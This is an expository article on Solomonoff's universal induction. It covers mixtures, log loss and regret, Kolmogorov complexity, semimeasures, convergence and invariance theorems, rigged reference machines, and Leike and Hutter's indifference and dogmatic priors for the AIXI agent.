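# Choosing a prior for universal induction, and the sequences that defeat it

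## Predicting a sequence from a prior: the basic concepts

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction that uses the same prior for every kind of data. A prior assigns a probability to every sequence the data might form, and the forecaster chooses it before seeing any data. The rules of probability then determine each prediction. Solomonoff's prior covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

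Experts disagree about what the theory of universal induction achieves. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it all but solves the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from past cases to future ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that no universal prediction method can exist. Can one prior, fixed in advance, learn whatever pattern the data contain? And what follows if someone can always construct a sequence that defeats it?

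### The prediction task

The data are bits that arrive one at a time. A predictor is a rule that takes the finite string of bits seen so far and returns a probability for each of the two possible next bits. For example, if 1 stands for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one, the predictor uses the record so far to give a probability of rain tomorrow. Once tomorrow's bit is known, we add it to the record and apply the rule again. Using bits loses little generality. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that one can rephrase classification, regression and concept learning as continuing a sequence, and one can encode any larger alphabet in bits.

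In this set-up, the bits may come from any source, including a coin, a physical process, or an opponent who knows the predictor and picks each bit to make it fail. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explicitly allows such an opponent.

Next-bit probabilities multiply. A predictor that gives 1/2 to a first 0 and then 3/4 to a second gives the string 00 a probability of 3/8. Multiplying in this way for every finite string produces a measure, which is a function μ that assigns 1 to the empty string and satisfies

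μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

for every finite string x. In words, the probability of seeing x divides without remainder between the two ways in which x can go on. To get back from the measure to the predictor, one divides: the probability that bit b comes after x is μ(xb)/μ(x). Taking this ratio is what conditioning on the data means. A measure and a predictor are therefore two forms of the same thing, except that the ratio has no value after a string of probability 0.

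The simplest measure is the uniform one, which gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. It is useless for learning, although it looks like the neutral choice for someone with no opinions. Whatever data it is conditioned on, it gives probability 1/2 to a 1 as the next bit. This is true even after a thousand zeros, because exactly half of the sequences that begin with a thousand zeros continue with a 1.

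Ebtekar and colleagues make the point more generally by counting functions. Suppose an unknown function sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and the data show that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of all the functions that fit these observations, equally many send 0 to 0, to 9 or to any other value, so the count does not favor the guess most people would make, that 0 goes to 0. Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because generalizing from them is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies. Predicting better than chance therefore requires some bias that is present before the data.

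### A mixture of three hypotheses

A mixture is a standard way of writing such a bias down. Take a list of hypotheses, each of them a measure νᵢ, and give each one a positive weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

A hypothesis here is anything that assigns a probability to every string. The forum post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that a single fixed sequence counts as a hypothesis, because it corresponds to the measure that gives probability 1 to every beginning of that sequence and 0 to every other string.

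Here is a mixture small enough to work out in full. "All zeros" has weight 1/4, "all ones" has weight 1/4, and a fair coin has weight 1/2. Suppose the first four bits are 0000. "All zeros" gave that string probability 1, "all ones" gave it 0 and the coin gave it 1/16, so

ξ(0000) = 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/2 · 1/16 = 9/32.

For five zeros the same sum is 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. The probability that a fifth 0 follows the first four is the ratio of this sum to the sum for four zeros, (17/64)/(9/32) = 17/18.

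Bayes' rule gives the same number. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the products to sum to 1. After 0000, the weight of "all zeros" has risen from 1/4 to 8/9, the coin's has fallen from 1/2 to 1/9, and that of "all ones" has fallen to 0. The prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights: 8/9 · 1 + 1/9 · 1/2 = 17/18. The table shows the update bit by bit.

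| Bits so far | Mixture's probability for them | Weight of "all zeros" | Weight of "all ones" | Weight of the coin | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 00 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 000 | 5/16 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 0000 | 9/32 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |

If the zeros go on, the last column climbs towards 1 without reaching it, because the coin always keeps some weight. Here, learning means that the probabilities converge on the right ones. Sterkenburg gives the general theorem that if the data come from any measure on the list, the mixture's predictions converge to that measure's predictions with probability 1 under that measure. So a forecaster only needs to know that the true hypothesis is on the list, not which one it is.

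### Log loss and regret

Convergence is a long-run property, so comparing predictors on actual data requires a score. A predictor's log loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss on a string x is −log₂ μ(x).

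On 0000 the three-part mixture has a total loss of −log₂(9/32), about 1.83 bits. More than half of that comes from the first bit, when the mixture gave 0 and 1 equal probability. On the same string, the coin loses 4 bits, "all zeros" loses nothing, and "all ones" has infinite loss from the first step.

Regret is a predictor's total loss minus that of another predictor on the same sequence. After 0000, the mixture's regret is 1.83 bits against "all zeros" and −2.17 bits against the coin. The negative value means that the mixture has lost less than the coin. If the zeros continue forever, the regret against "all zeros" rises towards 2 bits but never exceeds it.

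The limit of 2 bits comes from the weight of 1/4. Every term in the mixture's sum is zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x) for every string x.

A prior that gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of another's probability dominates it, and so a mixture dominates each of its own parts. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the inequality into a ceiling on regret:

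loss of ξ on x − loss of νᵢ on x ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

The ceiling is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits for "all zeros" and −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit for the coin. The derivation uses no assumption about the source of x, so the ceiling holds for every string, including one picked by an opponent who knew the mixture's formula. This makes it a stronger kind of guarantee than the convergence theorem.

The regret can reach this ceiling exactly. Suppose the bit after 0000 is a 1, to which the mixture had given a probability of only 1/18. That bit adds about 4.17 bits to the mixture's loss, bringing its total to 6. The coin's total is 5, so the regret is the full 1 bit. The coin is now the only hypothesis left, so the mixture gives probability 1/2 to every later bit.

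The guarantee therefore covers only the hypotheses on the list. The sequence 010101... rules out both fixed hypotheses after two bits, and the mixture then assigns probability 1/2 to each next bit, even though the pattern is obvious. Its loss after n ≥ 2 bits is n + 1. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to each alternating bit has zero loss, so the mixture's regret against it is also n + 1, which grows without bound. Adding an alternation hypothesis to the list would fix this case, but sequences such as 001001001... would remain unlearned. Solomonoff's solution was to list everything a program can compute, which requires an exact definition of a program.

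### Programs and the length of a description

The standard definition uses an abstract machine that Turing (1936) described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank. At each step, the current state and the symbol on the current square determine what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A table of these rules fully specifies the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that prints 0101... forever. In its first state, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters the second state; in the second, it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first.

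Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can perform any calculation that a fixed procedure can. The machine has unlimited tape and time, so "computable" here means computable in principle. Some computable tasks would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

Turing also showed that one machine can simulate all the others. A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and prints what that machine would have printed. The description is a program, and its length can be measured in bits.

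Kolmogorov complexity makes that length into a measure of simplicity. Fix a universal machine U, called the reference machine. The complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter contrast two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, so the shortest program has to contain the number itself, and K is roughly the 3,300 bits that a thousand decimal digits take up. Most strings are like the second number. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, which is not enough to print every string. The definition extends to an infinite sequence, whose K is the length of the shortest program that prints it without end, and to a predictor, whose K is the length of the shortest program that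 calculates its probabilities. K depends on the reference machine, so anyone who bases a prior on K has to choose which machine to use.

Programs bring one complication that the three-part mixture did not have. A program may print 00 and then run for ever without printing anything more. Treated as a hypothesis, it gives 00 probability 1 and gives nothing to either 000 or 001, so the two extensions no longer add up to the whole. A semimeasure is a measure with the condition relaxed to allow this:

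ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

Its value for the empty string may likewise be less than 1. The shortfall at x is the probability that the output stops there.

### Three grades of computability

There is no way to strike all such programs off the list beforehand, because Turing proved that no general process can determine whether a given machine will go on printing digits for ever. The more familiar version is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. If a program H always answered this correctly, one could write a program G that runs H on G itself and does the opposite, looping for ever if H returns "stops" and stopping if H returns "runs on". H would be wrong about G whichever answer it gave, so no such H exists.

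Quantities that depend on facts of this kind cannot be calculated exactly, but some are further from being computable than others. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, sort them into grades, three of which matter for universal priors.

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. The number π is computable, and so is each probability in the table above.

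A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value from below. For example, the quantity that is 1 if a certain program stops and 0 if it does not is lower semicomputable, because we can start with an estimate of 0, run the program, and raise the estimate to 1 if it stops. The estimate ends up right in every case, but while it is 0 nobody can tell whether it is final. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), can be approximated from above. We can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x. This estimate never increases, but it may not be final, because a shorter program that prints x may still be running. Since 2^(−K(x)) rises as K(x) falls, it is lower semicomputable.

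A quantity is limit-computable if a program's estimates of it eventually settle on the true value, though they may move in either direction before then. One example is whether exactly one of two given programs ever stops. The estimate starts at "no", changes to "yes" when one program stops, and returns to "no" if the other stops too. Leike and Hutter compare a program for such a quantity to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any moment for a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the program has run for long enough, but we can't know how long that is. Later estimates of a lower semicomputable quantity are never worse than earlier ones, but Sterkenburg notes that limit-computability does not guarantee even this.

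An ordinary machine cannot approximate quantities beyond the third grade. Reaching them requires a halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly reports whether any given program ever stops. Leike and Hutter therefore treat limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal predictor to guide practice.

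## Specifying a universal prior

Solomonoff wanted to assign a probability to every string without relying on facts about the world, much as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had sought a purely logical measure of how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models for calculating this probability. He thought the first was probably equivalent to the other three, and he offered few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the exact framework in 1970 and 1971.

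### A mixture of all computable measures

We can first try a list of every computable measure. Such a list exists because each computable measure has a program that calculates it, and programs are finite strings, which can be numbered. If the i-th measure on the list gets weight 2⁻ⁱ, the convergence theorem for mixtures covers every computable measure. That includes every sequence a program can print, such as the binary digits of π or the alternating bits that the three-part mixture could not learn. This mixture over all computable measures was one of Solomonoff's four models.

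A universal prior still assumes that the source of the data is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knows, does not share statisticians' computability restrictions. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers the class of computable sources large enough in practice, because finding a physical system that no program can compute would overturn the Church–Turing thesis.

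The more immediate difficulty is that no program can print the list. The reason is easiest to see for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every computable function that is defined for all whole numbers, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined everywhere. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so the list is missing g. A similar argument applies to computable measures. Filtering a list of all programs does not work either because, as Hutter notes, no general procedure can tell which of them calculate a measure.

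Solomonoff already saw that the resulting mixture is not computable. Choosing different weights cannot make it computable, because no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

### Admitting semimeasures

Levin's solution follows how computability theory treats functions. If we also allow functions that are undefined for some inputs, every program computes a function, so we can list the functions by listing the programs. The function g no longer causes a contradiction. If g is number k on the list, any value of g(k) would have to equal g(k) + 1. No number does, so the program for g runs for ever on input k.

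For priors, the corresponding step is to accept every lower semicomputable semimeasure. This relaxes the requirement of computability and also allows the probabilities of all strings of one length to sum to less than 1. The first change requires the second because, as Sterkenburg (2016) points out in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, every lower semicomputable measure is computable. A measure's probabilities for all strings of one length sum to exactly 1, so one can run the rising estimates until their sum reaches 0.999, at which point no estimate can be more than 0.001 too low. Lower semicomputability is therefore weaker than computability only when the total is unknown.

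Listing these semimeasures requires monotone machines. A monotone machine is a Turing machine that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, and never changes a bit it has written. If the input bits come from fair coin flips, the machine produces each possible output with a definite probability.

For example, a machine might print zeros forever if its first input bit is 0, print 00 and then nothing more if its input begins with 10, and copy the rest of its input to the output if its input begins with 11. The probability that the output begins with a given string is the sum of 2^(−length) over the minimal inputs that produce that string, meaning those that would no longer produce it without their last bit.

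| Output begins with | Minimal inputs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 10, 1100 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16 |
| 000 | 0, 11000 | 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32 |
| 001 | 11001 | 1/32 |

The probabilities of 000 and 001 add up to 9/16, which is 1/4 less than the probability of 00. The missing 1/4 is the chance that the input begins with 10 and the output stops.

Every monotone machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure in this way. To approximate it from below, we run the machine on all inputs in parallel and add 2^(−length) for each new minimal input we find. Levin showed that, conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives a detailed construction. Whenever the estimate of a string's probability rises, the construction assigns more inputs to that string to cover as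 much of the rise as possible. It chooses them from the inputs that already produce the string without its last bit and are still free. In the limit, the assigned inputs have exactly the right total probability. A program can therefore list all lower semicomputable semimeasures by listing all monotone machines.

### Two definitions of M

Some monotone machines are universal. The input to a universal monotone machine U begins with a codeword that identifies one machine on the list, and U then treats the remaining input as that machine would. The coin-flip definition of Solomonoff's prior is the probability that U's output begins with x when its input is random:

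M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p that make U print x and possibly more.

A program of 10 bits contributes 1/1,024 to the sum and a program of 20 bits contributes about a millionth, so strings with short programs receive most of the probability. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* records that Solomonoff introduced what is now called Kolmogorov complexity as an auxiliary concept while developing this prior.

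The mixture definition uses the sum from the previous section with a longer list:

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures νᵢ.

The weights must be positive, add up to at most 1 and be lower semicomputable themselves. Hutter uses wᵢ = 2^(−K(νᵢ)), which halves the weight for every extra bit in the shortest description of the hypothesis. For these weights to add up to at most 1, K must be the length of the shortest program from a prefix-free set, in which no program is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin flips can begin with at most one program from such a set, so the probabilities of flipping each program add up to at most 1. K has this meaning from here on.

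Researchers had long known that the two definitions agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that they give exactly the same class of priors. (They set aside the empty string, to which a coin-flip prior always gives probability 1 and a mixture always gives less.)

To get from coin flips to a mixture, group the programs of U by their codewords. If the codeword for machine i has length cᵢ, then random input begins with it with probability 2^(−cᵢ). After that, the output has the distribution that machine i produces from coin flips. So

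M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−cᵢ) νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ is the semimeasure of machine i. This is a mixture with weights 2^(−cᵢ).

One can turn a mixture into a universal machine fed by coin flips by giving each hypothesis codewords whose probabilities add up to its weight. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for example, gets one codeword of 2 bits and another of 3 bits, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If a program can only approach a weight from below, one adds codewords as the estimate rises. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the weights of a mixture.

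Hutter also describes the sum over programs, M, as a mixture of deterministic hypotheses, in which each program p has weight 2^(−length(p)). The mixture needs no separate entries for random sources, because averaging over many deterministic programs reproduces them. In the small machine above, each input that begins with 11 fixes its output, but together these inputs behave like a fair coin.

Like any mixture, M dominates its own parts, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−cᵢ) νᵢ(x). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the inequality with K in the exponent:

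M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) for every string x and every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν.

M is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it dominates. No computable measure dominates all computable measures.

Sterkenburg's 2015 paper extends the equivalence in another direction. The coin need not be fair. Any computable source of input bits will do, provided that it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With a coin that lands heads one time in three, and with all universal machines to choose from, one obtains exactly the same class of priors as with a fair coin. (For some sources one has to leave out the machines with a codeword that the source never produces.)

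### Leaking probability and the cost of normalizing

M leaks probability just as the small machine does, and Wood and colleagues showed that it leaks at every string. Given any program that prints an n-bit string x, we can prepend a fixed routine and a description of n, so that the combined program runs the original until n bits have appeared and then stops. This adds K(n) bits plus a constant to the program's length, so at least a fraction c·2^(−K(n)) of M(x) belongs to programs that stop at x, where c is a positive constant independent of x. The guaranteed leak is larger at lengths with short descriptions, such as one million, than at most other lengths of similar size.

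This lower limit also implies that some priors dominate the whole class without being mixtures of it. We can construct one from any dominating semimeasure by setting the probabilities of the first bit to exactly 1/2 each and halving the probabilities of all longer strings. The result still dominates the class, with constants half as large. Every mixture loses some probability at the first bit, so this prior, which loses none, is not a mixture.

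A forecaster who needs M's probabilities for the next bit to add up to 1 can use Solomonoff's normalization, which divides each by their sum. In the small example, the output 00 continues with 0 with probability 17/26, continues with 1 with probability 1/26, and stops with probability 8/26. Normalizing changes the first two probabilities to 17/18 and 1/18. Multiplying the normalized probabilities of a string's successive bits gives the string's probability under a measure. This measure gives every string at least as much probability as M does, so it still dominates the whole class.

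Normalization makes the prior only limit-computable, rather than lower semicomputable. The normalized prior divides by a quantity that a program can only approach from below, and when the estimate of the divisor rises, the estimate of the ratio falls. The estimates can therefore move in both directions. No other way of restoring the lost probability could produce a lower semicomputable universal prior, because a lower semicomputable measure would be computable, and a computable measure cannot dominate all the others. M's own next-bit predictions are also ratios, and they are also only limit-computable.

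Some researchers prefer to keep the leak and interpret it as the probability that the data come to an end. Sterkenburg (2026) objects that the framework is supposed to be general because bits can encode anything, which would include the end of the data. In Sterkenburg's view, semimeasures are mainly a technical device for making the list possible. A forecaster who has given up on computability anyway could use the mixture over computable measures, which has no leak and makes a more natural assumption about the source. One who accepts a limit-computable prior could ask why the list should not contain all the limit-computable measures. The case for M over these alternatives depends on how valuable it is to have a prior that a program can approach from below, given that its predictions lack this property.

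### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M learns any computable measure and that its total error has a fixed limit. Suppose that the data come from a computable measure μ. At each step t, let the gap be the difference between M's probability that the next bit is 1 and μ's. Then

Σₜ E[gapₜ²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where E stands for the average over the data that μ can produce, and the sum runs over infinitely many steps. Since the sum is finite, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. The same holds for the probability of a 0, so on such data M's two probabilities come to add up to 1 and the leak dies away.

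Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives a short derivation. By domination, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^(K(μ)) for every string x, so its natural logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2, and so is the average of that logarithm under μ. The logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and the average of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. This divergence is at least as large as the squared gap, so adding up the steps gives the theorem.

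For a measure with K(μ) = 100 bits, the limit is 100 × 0.693, or about 69.3. Each step with a gap of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so there can be at most about 6,930 such steps on average, however long the sequence runs. For gaps of 0.5 or more, the average is at most about 277 steps. The limit is proportional to K(μ), so a measure of 10,000 bits has a limit of about 6,930.

If the source is a single computable sequence with a 100-bit program, that program contributes at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the probability M assigns to each prefix of the sequence. M's total log loss on the sequence therefore never exceeds 100 bits. Each step at which M assigns the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so there are at most 100 such steps.

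These figures are exact only for a mixture with weights 2^(−K). For M in general, they hold up to an additive constant that depends on the reference machine. Hutter regards a constant of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2³⁰ (about a billion). A constant of 100 would double the limit in the example.

A bound that does not grow with the amount of data is strong compared with most results in statistics. If a forecaster mixes over all possible biases of a coin, the corresponding sum grows without limit, as roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of flips. Sterkenburg (2016) finds the difference less surprising than it looks, because there are only countably many computable sources, while the possible biases form a continuum. Hutter adds that M can predict the flips of a coin even when no program can compute its bias.

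The theorem does not determine when the errors come, so it offers no guarantee about the next bit after any given number of observations. Hutter showed that if the data so far are n ones, M's probability that a 0 comes next is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, but it jumps at numbers with short descriptions. After 2²⁰ ones, for example, M's probability of a 0 is much higher than after a typical number of ones of about the same size. The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so large jumps must be rare.

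### Domination and Occam's razor

The proof of the convergence theorem uses only one property of M, domination. Wood and colleagues observe that no other property is necessary, and that it remains open whether M's additional properties give it any advantage over other dominating priors. This matters for the larger claim that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

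Hutter gives every hypothesis a positive weight, following Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that is consistent with the data. The weight falls as the hypothesis's complexity K rises, because Occam advised preferring simple explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the resulting prior satisfies both principles. Solomonoff had already cited Occam's razor in 1964 as a reason to think that his model might be valid.

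Hutter also argues that the weights 2^(−K) are essentially the best possible. Any other weights w′ that a short program can approach from below give a way to describe each hypothesis μ in about −log₂ w′(μ) bits. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of any kind, so it can exceed this number only by a constant, roughly the length of the program for w′. The error limit from w′ can therefore be lower than the limit from 2^(−K) by at most a constant. Hutter adds a counting argument that for most measures μ, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

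Sterkenburg's 2016 paper sets out the argument from these results to Occam's razor in two steps. First, M gives more probability to continuations that make the data more compressible, which is a preference for simplicity. Second, M is reliable, in the sense that it converges to the truth for every source that a program can at least approach from below. The proposed conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

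Sterkenburg then restates both steps using Wood and colleagues' theorem. The priors are exactly the mixtures over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with any permitted weights. Using one of them means assuming that the source belongs to this class, and the argument shows only that they are reliable if that assumption is true. The same is true of a mixture over any other list of hypotheses, whatever the positive weights, so the simplicity of the hypotheses plays no part in the result.

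Two results from the 2015 paper further weaken the link with simplicity. When a fair coin supplies the input, programs of the same length are equally likely, and shorter ones are more likely than longer ones. This makes M look like a formal version of Occam's razor. Other input sources lack this feature but produce the same class of priors. Sterkenburg concludes that the feature belongs to one way of writing the priors down, not to the priors themselves.

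The other result concerns Hutter's claim that the weights 2^(−K) are optimal. The list of semimeasures includes the mixture with these weights, say as number k. Any universal mixture gives k some positive weight wₖ. We can take this weight away from k and divide it among the hypotheses that k mixes, so that hypothesis i receives an extra wₖ·2^(−K(i)). Every string keeps the same probability, but each hypothesis now has at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Hutter recommends. Every universal mixture is therefore optimal in Hutter's sense.

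Hutter could answer that wₖ may be extremely small, and that the weights 2^(−K) give a much better bound for hypotheses with short programs. This is correct for a fixed reference machine, but it relies on constants that the optimality argument ignores. Those constants depend on the machine, and any finite string has a short program on some machine.

A weaker kind of preference for simplicity is unavoidable. If positive weights add up to at most 1, no more than 100 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/100 or more, so every mixture over an infinite list must favor some hypotheses and give almost all the others very little. This holds for any ordering of the hypotheses, including orderings that nobody would call simple. Sterkenburg's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the convergence theorem justifies the razor. The theorem does show that M has a low limit on its total error if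 the source has a short program on the chosen machine, but it gives no reason to expect that the source has one.

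## Choosing the reference machine and the weights

The convergence theorem holds for every universal prior, so it gives a forecaster no reason to pick one over another. The definition leaves open the choice of reference machine or, equivalently, of the mixture's weights. (Users of minimum description length face a similar choice when they assign code lengths to hypotheses.) People usually defend this freedom by arguing that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant.

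### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c for which

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

The constant depends on the two machines but not on x. Since U can simulate any other machine, there is a finite string p, in effect a compiler, that makes U treat the rest of its input exactly as V would. If q is the shortest program that prints x on V, then p followed by q prints x on U. So K_U(x) is at most the length of p plus K_V(x), and c is the length of p. Exchanging the two machines gives the opposite inequality, usually with a different constant.

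The compiler turns every program for x on V into a program for x on U that is c bits longer, so M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x). On any sequence, the log loss of U's prior therefore exceeds that of V's prior by at most c bits.

The theorem assumes that someone fixes the two machines before looking at x, and Sterkenburg shows how much that order matters. If the machines are fixed and the sequence grows, the difference between the two complexities per bit goes to zero, because it is at most c divided by the length. If someone chooses the machines after seeing the string, the two complexities can differ by any amount. For example, a machine that accepts only inputs beginning with a thousand zeros adds a thousand bits to the complexity of every string, while a machine with a particular string built in can print that string from a single bit.

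The theorem also doesn't imply that two priors make the same predictions. Both converge to the truth on data from a computable source, but the philosopher Sven Neth has objected that their computable approximations need not. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, though such sequences can't be computable.

### Building a machine that favors a chosen continuation

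Suppose the data so far are twenty zeros, and someone wants a universal prior that expects a 1 next. Take an ordinary universal machine U and define a new machine V. If V's first input bit is 0, it prints twenty zeros and then ones forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs U on the rest of the input. V is universal, because putting a 1 in front of any program for U gives a program for V. Its prior is

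M_V(x) = ½·[1 if x agrees with the chosen sequence, otherwise 0] + ½·M_U(x).

For example, suppose U's prior gives probability 1/8 to twenty zeros and 1/1,024 to twenty zeros followed by a 1. The table compares the two priors, ignoring the small amount of probability lost at this step.

| | Ordinary machine U | Rigged machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of twenty zeros | 1/8 | 9/16 |
| Probability that a 1 comes next | 0.8% | 89% |
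| Log loss on the first twenty zeros | 3.00 bits | 0.83 bits |
| Log loss on the next bit if it is 0 | 0.01 bits | 3.18 bits |
| Total log loss after 21 zeros | 3.01 bits | 4.01 bits |

The same trick works for data of any length and for any computable continuation. V gives the chosen next bit a probability of at least 1/2, and that probability approaches 1 as M_U's probability for the data shrinks. So no finite amount of data makes all universal priors agree even roughly about the next bit.

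The bottom row shows why defenders of the theory are not alarmed. If the next bit is a 0, it rules out the one-bit program. From then on V's predictions are identical to U's, and its total loss is exactly one bit higher. V made a bad prediction at step 21, but its confident predictions of the earlier zeros had already offset most of the resulting loss.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a more extreme example. Someone tosses a coin a million times, then builds a machine that outputs the resulting string when given a one-bit program. An ordinary machine would almost certainly give the string a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), whereas the new machine gives it more than 1/2. Most people would call the new machine unnatural, but the theory has no definition of "natural" that excludes it.

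### The harm to a predictor

The length of a compiler therefore limits how much a bad machine can worsen prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter note that, on a computable sequence of complexity K, the probabilities that M gives to the wrong bits add up to at most K ln 2, so a machine that needs a 1,000-bit compiler can raise this limit by about 693.

This is a constant, but it may exceed the number of predictions the forecaster will ever make. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits, the theory does not guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m steps. A forecaster who will make only 500 predictions gets no useful guarantee from a limit of 693. The invariance theorem is reassuring only when the compiler is short compared with the amount of data.

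### Agents that act on a universal prior

The limit on harm fails when predictions guide actions. AIXI is Hutter's model of an ideal agent that uses a universal prior. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which give probabilities for observations and rewards given the agent's actions. It takes a weighted average of all lower semicomputable environments and picks the action with the highest expected future reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

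A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its false belief about an action it never takes can last forever. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct two universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly.

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent that cares only about its first m rewards. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads m extra bits at the beginning of each program. If the k-th bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's k-th action for the other one before passing it to the environment. Under random input the bits are independent fair coin flips, so the environment receives a random action whatever the agent chose, and the result of one action carries no information about the next bit.

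Suppose an agent acts for only one step and has two levers, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. Half of the prior's weight goes to this environment and half to the same environment with the levers swapped, so both levers have an expected reward of 1/2. In general, every policy has the same expected value over the agent's lifetime of m steps, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. The machine is still universal, because setting all the switches to 0 recovers the original one. But it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

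The *dogmatic prior* does not need a fixed lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ over environments, and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 at every later step. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

Since ξ is universal and still has a positive weight, ξ′ is universal too.

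While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, and rescaling them leaves ν with

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

and ξ with ε/(1 + ε), after any number of steps. The agent never gathers evidence against ν, because only a departure from π could produce it.

The agent also has no incentive to depart from π. A departure is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth π's expected reward under ξ. If that is more than ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

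With ε = 0.01, the weights are about 99% and 1%. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, another gives 1, and π always pulls the first. AIXI correctly learns that the first lever gives 0.02. Because that reward exceeds 0.01, AIXI keeps pulling the first lever and never tries the other.

The same thing can happen when the agent's task is prediction itself. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and π is right about every third bit and wrong about the others. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI guesses one bit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it maximizes only the next reward, however, it succeeds at prediction, because later rewards don't affect its choices.

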